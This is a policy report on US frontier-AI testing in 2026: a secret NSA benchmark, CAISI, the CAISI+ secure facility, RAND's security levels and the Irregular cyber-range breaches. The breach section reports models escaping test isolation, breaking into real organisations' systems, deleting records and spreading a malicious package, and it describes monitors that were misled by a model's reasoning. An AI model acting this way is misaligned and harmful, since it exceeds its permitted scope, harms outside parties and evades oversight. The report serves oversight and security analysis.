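The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. A White House official said that they had completed the framework and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

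On 3 September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the framework, criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, and an allegation that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. Keeping the framework secret makes the allegation hard to answer, though it isn't evidence of corruption. The framework was still unpublished a week later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). News reports from October and early November mention no release.

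The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks and threshold secret. If it published the tasks, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and foreign hackers could learn which attacks worry the NSA. If it published the threshold, a developer could tune a model to score just below it. These reasons don't apply to the review procedure. The government could say how long a review lasts, who may see a model, what happens to the copy afterwards and how a developer can challenge a decision.

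Some kind of review seems to be operating. During the dispute over AISI's access, an American official claimed that it already applied to every new frontier model in September. If that is right, the review covers more models than the order, whose 30-day access applies only to models above the threshold.

The secrecy also affects CAISI's civilian work. A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By the end of June, Republican Senator Ted Budd had asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing as far as possible. He argues in his letter that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator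 Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd also supports the NSA's role and wants it to work with CAISI.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices include confirming that an agent has been contained before letting it resume work, and notifying the government. CAISI therefore still publishes advice on running tests safely, but the public no longer gets its reports on how particular models performed.

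### Who should check the NSA's judgement?

The most detailed proposal for changing the order is in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy organisation. The Federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake in the benchmark.

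The order's wording is less clear than this criticism suggests. It directs the agencies to determine the threshold and says that the NSA's director shall make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase may refer only to the threshold, and the order says only that "the Federal Government" will decide whether a particular model is covered. The unpublished framework may settle this. The criticism has merit on either reading, because the same few agencies write the test and use it, and only they can see the full results.

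The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as outside assessors. The government sponsors FFRDCs, and outside organisations run them. The Federation names MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The FFRDCs already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies concerned. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

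The Federation accepts that an additional assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable. That depends on when the assessor does the work. Suppose an FFRDC needed 20 business days, or four weeks, with each model. If the NSA had to wait for the FFRDC's report, it would have only two of the order's 30 days left for its own work. If it instead took four weeks after receiving the report, the developer would wait eight weeks, almost twice the order's limit. Under a voluntary system, many developers would probably refuse to wait that long.

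The two teams could work at the same time, which would avoid most of the delay but require twice the staff and computing. An FFRDC could also help with the earlier decision on whether a model is covered, since the order sets no time limit for it. The developer would then have to hand over an unfinished model, and the finished one might be more capable.

A cheaper arrangement would have the FFRDC check the benchmark before any model arrives. Its staff could confirm that each task has a solution, that the scoring works and that the threshold corresponds to attacks that would matter in practice. The faulty instructions in AISI's July runs were a mistake of this kind. The FFRDC could later audit a sample of the NSA's decisions. Developers would lose no time, but an audit would come too late to correct a wrong decision about a model already on sale.

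The proposal is weaker on independence from the government. The four centres have no stake in a developer's success, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre. An assessor whose main client wrote the standard has a reason to understate its faults. Many of the Energy Department's national laboratories are also FFRDCs, and ten of the department's laboratories were founding members of TRAINS. One of them could check the NSA's work and would have less to lose by criticising it.

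The Federation also complains that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank that receives a powerful model several weeks early can look for weaknesses in its own systems before criminals have the same tool. It also gains an advantage over banks that the government and the developer did not choose, and those banks have no way to learn why they were left out. The Federation proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This proposal is easier to adopt than its other one because it would add no time to the testing of a model, and criteria such as "operates a regional power grid" would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

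### NIST's evaluation platform

Many useful tests require no clearance or classified building, only questions that the models have not seen before. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform for such tests, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas using data available nowhere else (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). ExecutiveGov describes the data as "sequestered", meaning that NIST does not share them.

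NIST has long experience with this method. In its tests of face recognition, developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes the scores. If the new platform follows that pattern, it could serve small companies and universities as well as the five developers that have agreements with CAISI. It would also give the public comparable results now that CAISI's own reports on models have stopped.

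The method is harder to apply to large language models. A face-recognition company can give NIST a copy of its program, but the developer of a frontier model usually keeps the weights on its own servers. NIST then has to send its questions there, and the developer could record them. NIST could replace the questions after each round, but that costs money. It could demand that the developer promise not to keep them, but such a promise is hard to check. It could also run the model on NIST computers, but it would then be responsible for guarding the weights.

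DualChem, a chemistry test that CAISI developed with Scale AI, illustrates what unpublished questions can measure. Scale also sells data and testing services to AI developers. The test has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it and announced the results in October 2026. The models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered roughly 67% correctly. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous.

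With Scale's help, CAISI got a test that its own small staff might have taken much longer to build. But Scale's customers include companies whose models such a test may grade, which again raises the question of who pays the testers. NIST could reduce this conflict of interest by holding the questions itself and running the tests with its own staff, if Congress funded the hiring.

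## A proposed high-security facility for holding model weights

CAISI could run developers' models itself only if it could protect the weights, and it has no building designed for that. The fullest plan for one is *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo by a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists. The plan would expand CAISI, which then had a budget of about $10 million a year, into a centre called CAISI+. It would stay within the Commerce Department but have its own secure computers.

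### What CAISI+ would contain

Most tests don't require a copy of the weights, but the Federation gives two reasons for bringing some models into a government building. Some tests need full access to the weights, as at AL3, and the Federation assumes that testers must then host the model themselves. Other tests, such as the nuclear ones, use government secrets, which make the computers a more attractive target for spies.

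The core of CAISI+ would be a small cluster of computers protected to Security Level 5 (SL-5), the highest level in a scheme devised at the research organisation RAND. It would be air-gapped, meaning no network would connect it to the outside world. For less sensitive tests, CAISI+ would borrow computing power from the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The think tank IAPS gives the laboratories a different job in a summary under the same title. The Energy and Defense Departments would supply classified rooms and computers for top-secret work that the Commerce Department can't originate. That division makes more sense for testing models on nuclear weapons, because the Energy Department already has the weapons data and the people who can judge a model's answers. The new building would then mainly protect companies' property, and fewer of its staff would need the highest clearances.

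The Federation estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It estimates that a standard Energy Department supercomputing facility costs $400–600 million to build. CAISI+ would have far less computing power, so much of its money would go on security and people. At the Institute for Progress's figure of about $350,000 per technical post, its 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $28–53 million a year, or between a third and two fifths of the running budget.

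The Federation divides the whole staff as follows:

| Function | Share of staff | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 40–60% | Evaluations, safety research, study of models' internal workings |
| Security operations | 25–35% | Red-teaming, tests for misuse and weapons risks, security management |
| Policy and strategy | 10–15% | Leadership, risk assessment, work with other agencies and countries |
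| Support | 15–20% | Legal work, purchasing, computer management, administration |

If the midpoints of the ranges are scaled to total 100%, a staff of 100 would include about 46 researchers, 27 people in security operations, 11 in policy and 16 in support.

The timetable looks optimistic. Construction of the SL-5 core would begin 12 to 18 months into the plan, and the Federation wanted the whole centre at full capacity by early 2027. The White House's request of $27 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2027 is also less than half the lowest estimate for running CAISI+, which doesn't include construction.

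### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. Each level describes the kind of attacker a system should be able to resist.

| Level | Attackers the system should resist |
|---|---|
| SL-1 | Amateurs |
| SL-2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL-3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders |
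| SL-4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL-5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

SL-5, the top security level, differs from SL-4 in how high a priority the attacking state places on stealing the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn SL-5 into requirements for data centres, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" an operation to which a state gives top priority. A site could therefore meet the definition and still have its weights stolen.

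The RAND report identifies 38 types of attack for stealing model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. An air gap blocks attacks that depend on an internet connection, but staff must still carry in models, software updates and spare parts, and carry out results. The weights of a very large model fit on a pocket-sized drive, so an SL-5 site would need guards, searches and close control of every storage device.

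A site that kept one link for sending out results could limit that link's speed. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy 2.1 terabytes (TB) of weights in 28 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, which is ample for written results, the same theft would take more than six months, and staff would have a good chance of noticing it.

The hardware is harder to secure, since a state might tamper with a chip before it reaches the building. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends stronger protection of supply chains for this reason. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), engineers also still have to design and manufacture suitable tamper-proof enclosures for servers.

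A foreign intelligence service can spend years recruiting or threatening one employee, so an SL-5 site would have to vet its staff thoroughly and never leave anyone alone with the weights. It would also have to protect knowledge that can leak despite an air gap. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable training method in a short conversation, or learn it from a glimpse of a screen. Testers with AL3 access to several companies' models would see many such methods.

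No site is publicly known to have reached SL-5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there. The Federation cites the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which judged that neither existing data centres nor AI developers could stop a state from stealing model weights, and that reaching SL-5 would take new research as well as construction. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but expected this to become less common.

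The central part of CAISI+ is therefore partly a research project, and its cost estimate deserves less confidence than one for an ordinary computing centre.

### Would 128 to 512 GPUs be enough?

The Federation suggests that the secure cluster could be small, with 128 to 512 state-of-the-art GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. It compares this with xAI's Colossus cluster, which had 200,000. The 128–512 range comes from other researchers' hypothesis about a "Trusted AI Verification and Evaluation Cluster".

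The name suggests a link to research on international AI agreements, in which rival states need a computer they all trust. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that the parties can guard together. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a data centre that each side can inspect and that runs checks without revealing private data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses neutral data centres that the parties would build jointly. Verifying one claim about a model can take much less computing than a month of dangerous-capability tests, so the range needs checking against the work CAISI+ would do.

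A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would take up 1.05 TB at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter and 2.1 TB at 16 bits. GPUs commonly have 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the weights alone would need 14 GPUs at 8 bits or 27 at 16 bits. Even the smallest cluster in the range could hold four copies of the weights at 16 bits.

Newer chips have more memory. Tom's Hardware's *Exacluster reveals one of the industry's first clusters based on Nvidia's H200* describes a cluster of 144 GPUs with about 20 TB of memory in total. Its number of chips is near the bottom of the range, but it could hold nine copies of the model at 16 bits.

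Fine-tuning needs much more memory than running the model. Under a standard method, the computer stores each weight, a correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. For this model that comes to 16.8 TB, which would fill 210 GPUs of 80 GB each before counting intermediate results, so a cluster of 128 such GPUs could not fine-tune it this way.

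Testers could instead freeze the weights and train a small add-on, which takes little more memory than running the model and would be enough for many tests. But a thief with a copy of the weights could retrain all of them, so testers need the larger cluster to find out the worst a thief could do.

Long agent runs also use memory, because the model stores data about every token in its context. The amount varies greatly with the model's design. At 100 kilobytes per token, an agent with 200,000 tokens in context would need 20 GB, and 100 such agents running at once would need 2 TB, almost as much as the weights at 16 bits. Time may be a tighter limit than memory. An agent that wrote 10 million tokens at 50 tokens per second would take more than two days, and a careful test repeats each task several times.

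For a model of about a trillion parameters, 128 GPUs are enough for prompting, agent runs and light fine-tuning, and about 250 would allow full fine-tuning. These numbers would be too low for a much larger model. At 5 trillion parameters, the 16-bit weights would fill 125 of the 80 GB GPUs, and full fine-tuning would need at least 1,000. Leading developers do not usually publish the sizes of their models, so the designers of CAISI+ should ask for them before ordering chips.

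Buying the chips would be easier than protecting the facility from a foreign intelligence service. Harvard's Kempner Institute has 1,144 GPUs, according to its *Kempner AI Cluster*. That is more than twice the top of the range, but nobody expects a university cluster to withstand such an attack.

### What one evaluation would cost

The cost of each evaluation depends heavily on how many models the facility receives. The memo sets no target, so the table divides the Federation's running costs by three illustrative workloads. The last column assumes a working year of 250 days and a stay of 20 business days per model, the EU code's figure.

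| Evaluations a year | Running cost of each | Models in the building at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.7–15.5 million | 1 |
| 20 | $3.4–7.8 million | 2 |
| 40 | $1.7–3.9 million | Up to 4 |

Most of the cost is fixed, because guards, secure computers and permanent staff cost nearly the same whether the building holds one model or none. Doubling the number of evaluations therefore almost halves the cost of each one, until the centre runs out of staff or GPUs. Full fine-tuning of two models at once, each with a trillion parameters, would take at least 420 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and four models would take 840.

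These figures overstate the cost of testing alone, since the budget also pays for research and for advising the president in emergencies, but they leave out construction. The set-up cost, spread over ten years at 20 evaluations a year, would add between $0.8 million and $1.4 million to each evaluation.

A voluntary system makes the number of users hard to predict. If developers sent only ten models a year, Congress might reasonably ask why each test cost up to $15 million when CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations on a far smaller budget.

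### Where to put it

The choice of site depends more on people and on how the weights are moved than on power. The cluster of 144 GPUs that Tom's Hardware describes uses about 100 kilowatts. At the same rate, 512 GPUs would use roughly 360 kilowatts, which a site in any of the likely places could supply.

A site in the San Francisco Bay Area would be close to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This would help because running a model takes the developer's own software as well as the weights, and the engineers who know that software couldn't log in to an air-gapped computer remotely. They would have to visit, probably more than once. But the government would be competing for staff in the most expensive market for AI talent, and few local AI specialists have security clearances.

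A site near Washington would instead be close to NIST and the NSA, which both have their main campuses in Maryland, and to many people who already hold clearances. Officials could see a result in person on the same day. But CAISI+ would still need a new building, since the Federation notes that NIST's offices are reportedly "crumbling". Developers' engineers would also have to fly across the country to fix a model that failed to start.

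The national laboratories already have guarded sites, classified computers and cleared scientists, so using them would save time. But many engineers at AI companies are not American citizens, and a weapons laboratory can't easily let them in. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. Their advice concerns international agreements, but it would apply to CAISI+ if the United States wanted other countries to inspect the building.

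A courier can carry 2.1 TB of weights on an encrypted drive, whose contents are useless to a thief without the key. The weights are most exposed when someone prepares the copy and when someone unlocks it. Both steps are necessary at any distance, so a site near the developers would save engineers' time more than it would reduce risk.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory about an hour's drive from San Francisco, has cleared staff and experience with classified supercomputers, and developers' engineers could reach it by car. A building just outside the weapons area, with its own entrance, might ease the problem of admitting foreign visitors. Livermore looks like a better site than Washington if the facility's main purpose is to hold companies' weights, but Washington is better if the main purpose is to brief the president quickly.

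### A National AI Laboratory to employ the experts

A secure building does not solve CAISI's difficulty in hiring. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), the National AI Laboratory (NAIL). An outside organisation would run it, so its staff would not be civil servants and could earn more. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap.

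CAISI would oversee the laboratory, which would evaluate models, study their internal workings, develop standards and advise on export controls. The laboratory would let its researchers publish, which the Federation expects to attract people tired of company secrecy.

The Federation describes two possible sizes for the facility. The smaller would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It compares the larger to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

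That comparison understates the pay problem. The budget works out at about $186,000 per employee, including buildings, computers and overheads, which is too little to hire many researchers who could earn several times as much in industry. A laboratory that paid competitive salaries on the same budget would have to be much smaller.

The laboratory would also take time to create. The Commerce Department would have to show that no existing institution could meet the need. When the department created its cybersecurity FFRDC, 17 months passed between the first public notice in April 2013 and the contract in September 2014. AI is developing fast enough that several generations of models could appear before the laboratory tested its first model.

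The NAIL and CAISI+ proposals complement each other more than they compete. NAIL covers pay and organisation but includes no SL-5 facility, and many of its projects would need no clearance. CAISI+ includes a secure building but relies on special government hiring rules and bonuses to staff it. An FFRDC could employ the specialists while CAISI controlled the building and decided which models entered it, though developers would then have to trust two organisations instead of one.

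### Who would pay to use it

The Energy Department already lets outside researchers use its supercomputers, X-ray sources and other scientific equipment at what it calls user facilities. Researchers whose proposals win approval generally pay nothing if they intend to publish their results and the full cost if they keep them private.

The rule is attractive because it spends public money on public knowledge and charges companies for work that gives them a private advantage. A university group testing published models could use the second pool of computing at no charge. A developer that wanted a confidential check of its new model would pay, and the largest developers could afford $3.4–7.8 million.

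The full-cost rule does not fit the most important tests. Testers can't publish whether a model solved a problem in nuclear weapon design, although the public benefits when they learn the answer. Under the rule, a developer would have to pay millions of dollars for a test the government wanted, and it could decline if testing were voluntary. The government should pay for tests of national security risks whether or not anyone may publish the results.

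For other tests, a version of the rule could encourage openness. A developer might pay nothing if it agreed in advance to let the testers publish a redacted report within, say, 60 days of the model's release, and pay the full cost if it refused. A fixed public tariff would be safer than a fee negotiated with each company, because testers would have no reason to please the customer. The approval process would also need to change, because user facilities often take months to choose among research proposals on scientific merit, and a developer about to release a model needs a date within weeks.

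### Several companies' weights in one place

The main objection to CAISI+ is that a store of several companies' weights would be a valuable target for any intelligence service. Government custody would not guarantee their safety: in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools widely believed to have come from the NSA. A theft might also go unnoticed, as SecurityWeek points out, because a skilled intruder can copy the weights without changing the original. If a stolen model later appeared abroad, the developer and the government might each blame the other.

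The Federation replies that it requires SL-5 because of this danger. It says CAISI+ should not host model weights at all if the government can't build a secure enough cluster in time, and accepts that this would severely limit CAISI+'s work. This rule is sensible but would be difficult to keep, because a director who had spent $200 million on a building that reached only SL-4 would be under great pressure to open it anyway. An independent team would have to judge whether the site was ready, and would need the power to keep it closed.

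CAISI+ could also hold fewer models at once if staff erased each one when its test ended. With 20 evaluations a year of 20 business days each, the building would then contain only one or two models on an average day, so a single break-in would yield those instead of a year's collection. An intruder who stayed hidden for months could still copy each model as it arrived.

The risk CAISI+ adds depends on how well developers guard their own copies of the weights. A thief who wants one company's model will target the least secure site that holds it. A second copy in a government facility at SL-5 adds little danger if the developer's data centre is at SL-3. If the developer's site is more secure than the government's, the thief will target the government's copy, so the company has good reason to keep its weights in its own data centre and let testers connect to them there.

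Even if CAISI+ kept out spies, journalists and competitors might obtain a company's secrets by requesting the centre's records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to many government documents. IAPS lists an exemption for sensitive commercial information among the steps for the first six months. Developers would probably ask for this exemption before sending anything. A broad exemption could hide the centre's findings from the public, so Congress would do better to limit it to details such as a model's design and training methods.

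## Irregular: one contractor's test range used by several developers

Irregular, a private company, owns a test range that rival developers already share, whereas CAISI+ is only a plan. Irregular's chief executive helped write RAND's report on protecting model weights. In 2026 a fault in the range let models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reach the internet, where they broke into the systems of real organisations.

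### The firm and its clients

Dan Lahav, the chief executive, and Omer Nevo, the chief technology officer, founded Irregular in 2023. The company was formerly called Pattern Labs and is headquartered in Tel Aviv. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* puts its staff at roughly 45, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports offices in Israel and the United States.

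Irregular's customers are the developers whose models it tests. Before the breaches, Ynetnews' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI* named the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among its customers. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that the firm has said it earns millions of dollars a year. It has raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia wrote at the time that Irregular works from inside AI companies and has "unprecedented access" to their models, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

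That phrase doesn't necessarily mean access to weights. Anthropic's current rules for outside testers are written for a setup in which the model stays on the developer's servers and the range connects to it over a network. Developers give Irregular access to models without the usual filters against hacking. The Claude models in the 2026 tests had no such filters, but they kept their safety training, so they were not "helpful-only" versions.

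### How the range is meant to work

A cyber range has to look real to the model while staying isolated from the real world. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of whether a model could help a dishonest employee at a medium-sized company steal from the company's database. Irregular invents a name for the company and simulates its network. The model is given an objective, the company's name and the internal addresses where it should find the target. To succeed, the model has to complete several stages of an attack and try to avoid detection.

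Irregular scores some tests by how effectively the model attacks its target. In others, the task is impossible and the score depends on which methods the model tries, according to The Indian Express. The developer gets the results along with advice on safeguards.

A job usually involves thousands of runs or more. Irregular tests the model that the developer plans to release and at least one other for comparison, typically within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for people to review the runs. The runs in which Claude models broke into real systems each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the longest would take up nearly half of a 72-hour job.

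The range can't be completely sealed off, because the model's instructions have to come in from the developer's servers, so testers need to check that this is the only connection. They can try every other route out before they start, watch network traffic during the runs and search the logs afterwards. They also need to make sure that no fictional company in the range has the name of a real one. Irregular normally checked these names, but it missed a little-known website whose address matched one of its fictional companies.

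### The breaches, from Gemini to Muse Spark

Irregular tested Google's Gemini in May. It had meant to keep the model offline, but the test environment had internet access. The model got into systems at three real companies, one of which had the same name as the fictional company Gemini was supposed to attack. Google says the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped each time it identified them as real.

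Google learned of the breaches from Irregular at the end of July and made sure that the three companies knew. It did not tell the public, because it thought the model had done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed the breaches only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal uncovered them, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

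Anthropic had made its own disclosure on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular had built the test environment, but Anthropic wrote the instructions to the model and says it regularly runs such tests before a release. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Either company could have caught the mistake by testing the connection first.

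Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations:

- Opus 4.7 attacked the first in four separate runs. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later account, it also deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter more of that company's infrastructure.
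- An unreleased research model got into the third organisation's application and stopped after concluding that its target was real.

Anthropic found these incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in a separate incident. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August it found that the search had missed some records. These contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

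OpenAI (2026) followed on 4 August. Six days earlier, Irregular, which ran the tests, had told the company that OpenAI models had attacked a real website, again because the site's name matched a fictional target's. Irregular had found no effects beyond the website's own data.

Meta said on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness in an outside service, which it did not name. It attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta, too, had learned of the breach from Irregular. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* cites a report by The Information that the model also altered the victim's internal systems. Irregular replied that the fault was the same one Anthropic had already disclosed.

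The open internet connection must have affected several test scenarios, although Irregular traces the fault to one. Anthropic's first three incidents each came from a different scenario, and only one of them involved a duplicated name. The number of victims is unclear. Irregular says different models attacked the same real domain, so adding up the developers' figures would count some victims more than once.

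### A one-day repair after six months

Lahav told a conference in London in November that human error and time pressure had caused the fault, and that Irregular had fixed it within a day. But the companies had no reliable way to detect the fault. A Claude model had got out in January, and nobody noticed until late July.

A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress made a similar criticism before the January incident became public. The earliest breach then known had gone undetected for about three months, and the letter says that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic concedes much of this. It wrote that its work to strengthen security that spring missed "third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most, software only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

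Irregular says such incidents are hard to spot. A model on a cyber range behaves like an attacker in every run, so ordinary security software raises alarms constantly. The models went out of bounds in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

Even a rate that low matters because testers run so many simulations. At 1 in 10,000, a job of 5,000 independent runs would have a 39% chance of containing at least one incident. Checking a small sample of the runs would probably miss it.

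Irregular published its own account on 14 August. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the account added nothing to the developers' disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different ideas of how the tests would run. Irregular now plans to document the set-up of every test with its clients. It also plans to recheck invented names before each run, since someone can register a matching website at any time, and to publish a white paper on running cyber tests safely.

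### Anthropic's halt and its new rules for ranges

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal ones and had resumed external ones by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The external pause lasted at most 39 days. The pause covered outside cyber tests of unreleased models in general, so evaluators whose own ranges worked properly also had to wait.

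Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to using a range that, by default, has no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. It also asks them to check this before every evaluation and to have the model itself look for ways out. The model does this under close human supervision, preferably inside a second sealed environment, and is told to stop and report any way out it finds.

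During a test, a monitor has to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond the permitted targets, the monitor must end the run and alert a person.

Another rule has testers tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." A model that believes it has no access may take a real website for a simulated one, whereas the instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

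Instructions alone are weak protection, though. Anthropic at first described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. A simulation is an imperfect guide to what a model would do on the real internet, but at these rates a range that depends on the model's restraint is clearly unsafe.

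The monitor also needs to be independent of the model's reasoning. One type that Anthropic tested reads that reasoning after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was a simulation. The new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for targets elsewhere. But Irregular sometimes sets impossible tasks to see what a model will try. It could keep most of the benefit by using extremely hard but solvable tasks, or by telling the model that it may give up.

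Irregular and AISI both argue that controlled internet access can make a test more realistic. Anthropic's rules allow it only as an exception, and for each exception Anthropic will work with the tester to judge whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the test's limits.

These are one developer's conditions, and Irregular has at least four clients. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers. If each developer writes its own rules, Irregular may have to reconfigure the range between jobs, and each change is another chance to make the kind of mistake that caused the breaches. It would be safer to apply the strictest client's rules to every client and agree any exception in writing.

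### Would four separate ranges have been safer?

Suppose four developers each have their own range, and each range has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. The chance of at least one fault is then about 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴). If the developers share one range with the same 5% chance, any fault affects all four.

| | Four separate ranges | One shared range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer is affected | 18.5% | 5% |
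| Chance that all four are affected | 0.0006% (1 in 160,000) | 5% |
| Expected number of developers affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When developers share a test range, a fault is less likely to occur at all but much more likely to affect all of them at once. The expected number of developers affected is the same as with separate ranges. A shared range may still be worse for the public, because four capable models loose on the internet in the same months are harder to deal with than one.

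The calculation assumes that faults in separate ranges are independent, that a shared range is as likely to fail as a private one, and that a fault affects every user. None of these assumptions is quite right. Four ranges running the same software could all inherit one error. Developers who shared a range could pool their money to pay for better checks. If that cut the risk of a fault from 5% to 2%, the expected number of developers affected would fall to 0.08. If a busy schedule raised the risk to 8%, the expected number would rise to 0.32.

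Sharing also means that a fault needs to be discovered and repaired only once for every user to benefit, an advantage the table leaves out. If each of four clients independently had a 30% chance of noticing a fault in a given month, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of them noticed it.

This happened in July 2026, though late. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular told OpenAI two days later, and Google heard by the end of the month. With four separate ranges, the other three developers might have gone on testing without knowing that anything was wrong. A shared range is therefore better than separate ones if its clients keep looking for faults and report them at once, but worse if each client assumes that somebody else has checked.

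### Paid by the companies it tests

Irregular depends on the companies whose models it tests for income. If its four known clients supplied most of its revenue in equal shares, losing one would cost it almost a quarter of that revenue. The $80 million from investors would help it absorb that loss, but those investors presumably expect it to keep the largest developers as customers.

People usually worry that a tester in this position will give lenient results. The events of 2026 provide no direct evidence of leniency, because Irregular's ordinary findings go to its clients and outsiders can't compare them with anyone else's.

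There is better evidence that Irregular puts its clients' wishes first when deciding what to tell the public. On 7 August The Record reported that Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected other clients, although it had told Google about the fault more than a week earlier. Irregular wrote that it had timed its account of 14 August to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", yet Google's confirmation came five weeks after that account. AISI had a comparable failure on its own ranges that July and published a count of its models' unsanctioned actions within about a week.

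Security contractors normally keep their clients' secrets, and one that exposed them would soon lose its clients. But here the people most at risk were outsiders who had never agreed to take part in a test.

Clients can also affect the work by setting deadlines. Lahav blamed time pressure for the error, and a developer with a release date has reason to want results in 48 hours. A tester who asks for another week to check the network risks losing the job to a faster competitor.

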